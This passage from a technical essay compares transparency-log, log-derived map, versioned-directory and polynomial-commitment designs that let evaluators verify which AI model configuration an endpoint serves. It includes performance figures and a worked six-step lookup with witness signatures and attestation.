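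Auditing is the only workload that newer cryptography could cut sharply. With a hash tree, an auditor does about as much computation as the server. *Transparent Dictionaries from Polynomial Commitments* (Hafezi, Shirzad and colleagues) estimates that auditing WhatsApp's directory takes 200 MB of hashing every five minutes. That is 58 GB a day, over 100 times the replay for the larger of the two invented providers, so outside auditors could handle either one.

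IronDict, a design by Hafezi and colleagues, is meant to let ordinary users audit as well. It treats the whole directory as one polynomial and proves statements about it with a few short openings. For a billion entries, the audit proof is 8 kB and a laptop checks it in 35 milliseconds, however many entries changed. With hourly epochs, each of the larger provider's customers could audit the directory with 192 kB of data a day instead of 500 MB.

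The server in their tests had 144 processor cores and 1.1 TB of memory, published about every 15 minutes and handled over 1,000 updates a second, while the larger provider needs about six. The version they tested requires large public parameters from a setup that customers may have to trust, as does the structure of Tomescu and colleagues. The invented provider would gain little, since 192 kB of proofs a day is almost as much as the 200 kB of entries.

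### How fast current log software is

For the log itself, speed is not a concern in either case. Transparency.dev's *Tessera Storage Performance* gives measurements for Tessera, the log software Google now recommends. The last column adds how long each machine would need for the larger provider's 500,000 daily changes:

| Machine | Entries per second | Average wait until an entry was in the log | Time for 500,000 entries |
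|---|---|---|---|
| Server with fast solid-state disks | about 10,000 | 3.1 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Virtual machine with a pair of hard disks | about 2,900 | 6.0 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Smallest free machine on Google Cloud | over 1,500 | 1.2 seconds | 6 minutes |
| The same machine with its own MySQL database | about 300 | 1.1 seconds | 28 minutes |

These figures come from the developers' own tests at full load, and the developers advise operators to measure on their own hardware. The hard-disk test ran without a feature that filters out duplicate entries, and the rate fell to about 1,600 with the filter on. The invented provider can leave the filter off because its mapping rule already skips an entry that repeats a version number.

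Published figures from other logs support this. In Transparency.dev's *Tessera v1.0 is here*, the Swiss network operator IPng Networks reports reaching 18,000 entries a second. Existing certificate logs receive roughly 300 certificates a second, according to Transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT*. Those logs' rate is about 50 times the larger provider's rate of change.

There are no comparable current measurements for the map. The closest come from a 2015 test of the CONIKS prototype. At that speed, processing one hour of the larger provider's changes would take just under a minute.

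### One lookup from the label to the machine

Suppose a research group's program is about to run a safety test on `chat` at 14:35. The invented provider uses an hourly log-derived map and offers attestation. The program already has the provider's public keys, a list of ten witnesses, the rule that six must sign, and the chip makers' certificates. Valsorda compares such a set of rules to a public key because a client can use it to verify an answer offline and always get the same result. The program last looked up `chat` yesterday and found version 6.

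1. *Label.* The program takes the name exactly as it will appear in the request, checks it against the naming rule and verifies the VRF proof. If the spelling is invalid, the research group has made a mistake in its settings. If the VRF proof fails, the answer may belong to another label, or the provider may have replaced its VRF key. The program should stop, because a record found at the wrong path says nothing about `chat`.

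2. *Proof.* The program hashes the record together with the 13 hashes beside its path. The result must equal the map root in the last entry of the map checkpoint log, and the provider must have signed that log's checkpoint. A mismatch usually points to a damaged answer or a faulty server, so the program can try again over another connection. If it receives a valid absence proof instead, the provider has recorded nothing under this name, and the group shouldn't test a model that it can't identify.

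3. *Newest version.* The record is version 7, which fits with yesterday's version 6. The program also compares the map root with the one that an outside auditor got by replaying the log to the same entry. (In a versioned directory, it would check the SEEMless proofs or the IETF ladder at this point.) A version below 6 would mean that the provider had broken the mapping rule or used an older log. If the roots differ, either the provider or the auditor has made an error, and anyone can find out which by replaying the log. If the auditor hasn't published its root yet, the program can wait or record that this check is still open.

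4. *Checkpoint age.* The map covers the log up to 14:00, so it is 35 minutes old and within the 63-minute limit. The times on the witnesses' signatures are also just after 14:00. If the checkpoint were too old, the program would have to treat the configuration as unknown.

5. *Witnesses.* Eight of the ten witnesses have signed, two more than the program requires. With only five signatures, it couldn't rule out that the provider was showing it a separate log.

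6. *Attestation.* The program connects to `chat` and checks that the machine's report belongs to this connection and that version 7 lists its measurement. If it doesn't, the program sends no prompts and looks up the record again, since the provider may have just published a new one. If the mismatch lasts longer than the staleness bound of 64 minutes, the request is reaching the wrong machine or the record is false. The report doesn't name `chat`, so it can't show an outsider which endpoint the machine was serving.

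Without the attestation report, the whole exchange takes about 2.5 kB, including the record and the witnesses' signatures. The program should store all of it with the test results.

If the provider offers no attestation, the check ends at step 5. The group can report that it tested `chat` while version 7 was the recorded configuration, but it can't claim to have tested the model in that record. Attestation methods are also still new. The *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* includes among its research questions how remote attestation could ensure that deployed systems match the ones evaluators tested.

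### Which design for which provider

The log-derived map is the best choice for the invented provider. Its lookups are the smallest, and an auditor can check all 5,000 labels using 200 kB of data a day. Its main weakness is that customers rely on someone replaying the log, so the provider should get at least two outside groups to commit to doing this before launch.

The larger provider should use a versioned directory, which lets it hide which changes belong to which customer. Each customer has a reason to check their own label and some knowledge of what the record should contain.

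| Provider | Design | Assumption that would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Offers only dated snapshots whose configuration never changes | Plain log with inclusion proofs, and monitors who check that no name has two entries | If even one name can move to a new configuration, customers need a proof of the newest version |
| A few dozen public endpoints and a few changes a week | Plain log, replayed in full by each customer | If customers' programs keep no data between jobs, a log-derived map saves them the download |
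| 5,000 mostly public labels, 200 changes a day | Log-derived map | If no outside group will replay the log, the IETF protocol lets customers check the newest version themselves |
| The same provider's private endpoints, where the dates of changes are sensitive | Versioned directory beside the public map | If customers like Acme won't monitor their own labels, hiding the links between versions also hides skipped versions from everyone who might look |
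| 10 million customer-specific labels, 500,000 changes a day | Versioned directory with hidden labels | If the labels are public product names, a log-derived map works with auditors who can process 500 MB a day |
| The same larger provider, with customers who accept no outside auditor | Polynomial commitments, as in IronDict | If customers reject the setup or nobody maintains production software, outside auditors remain necessary |
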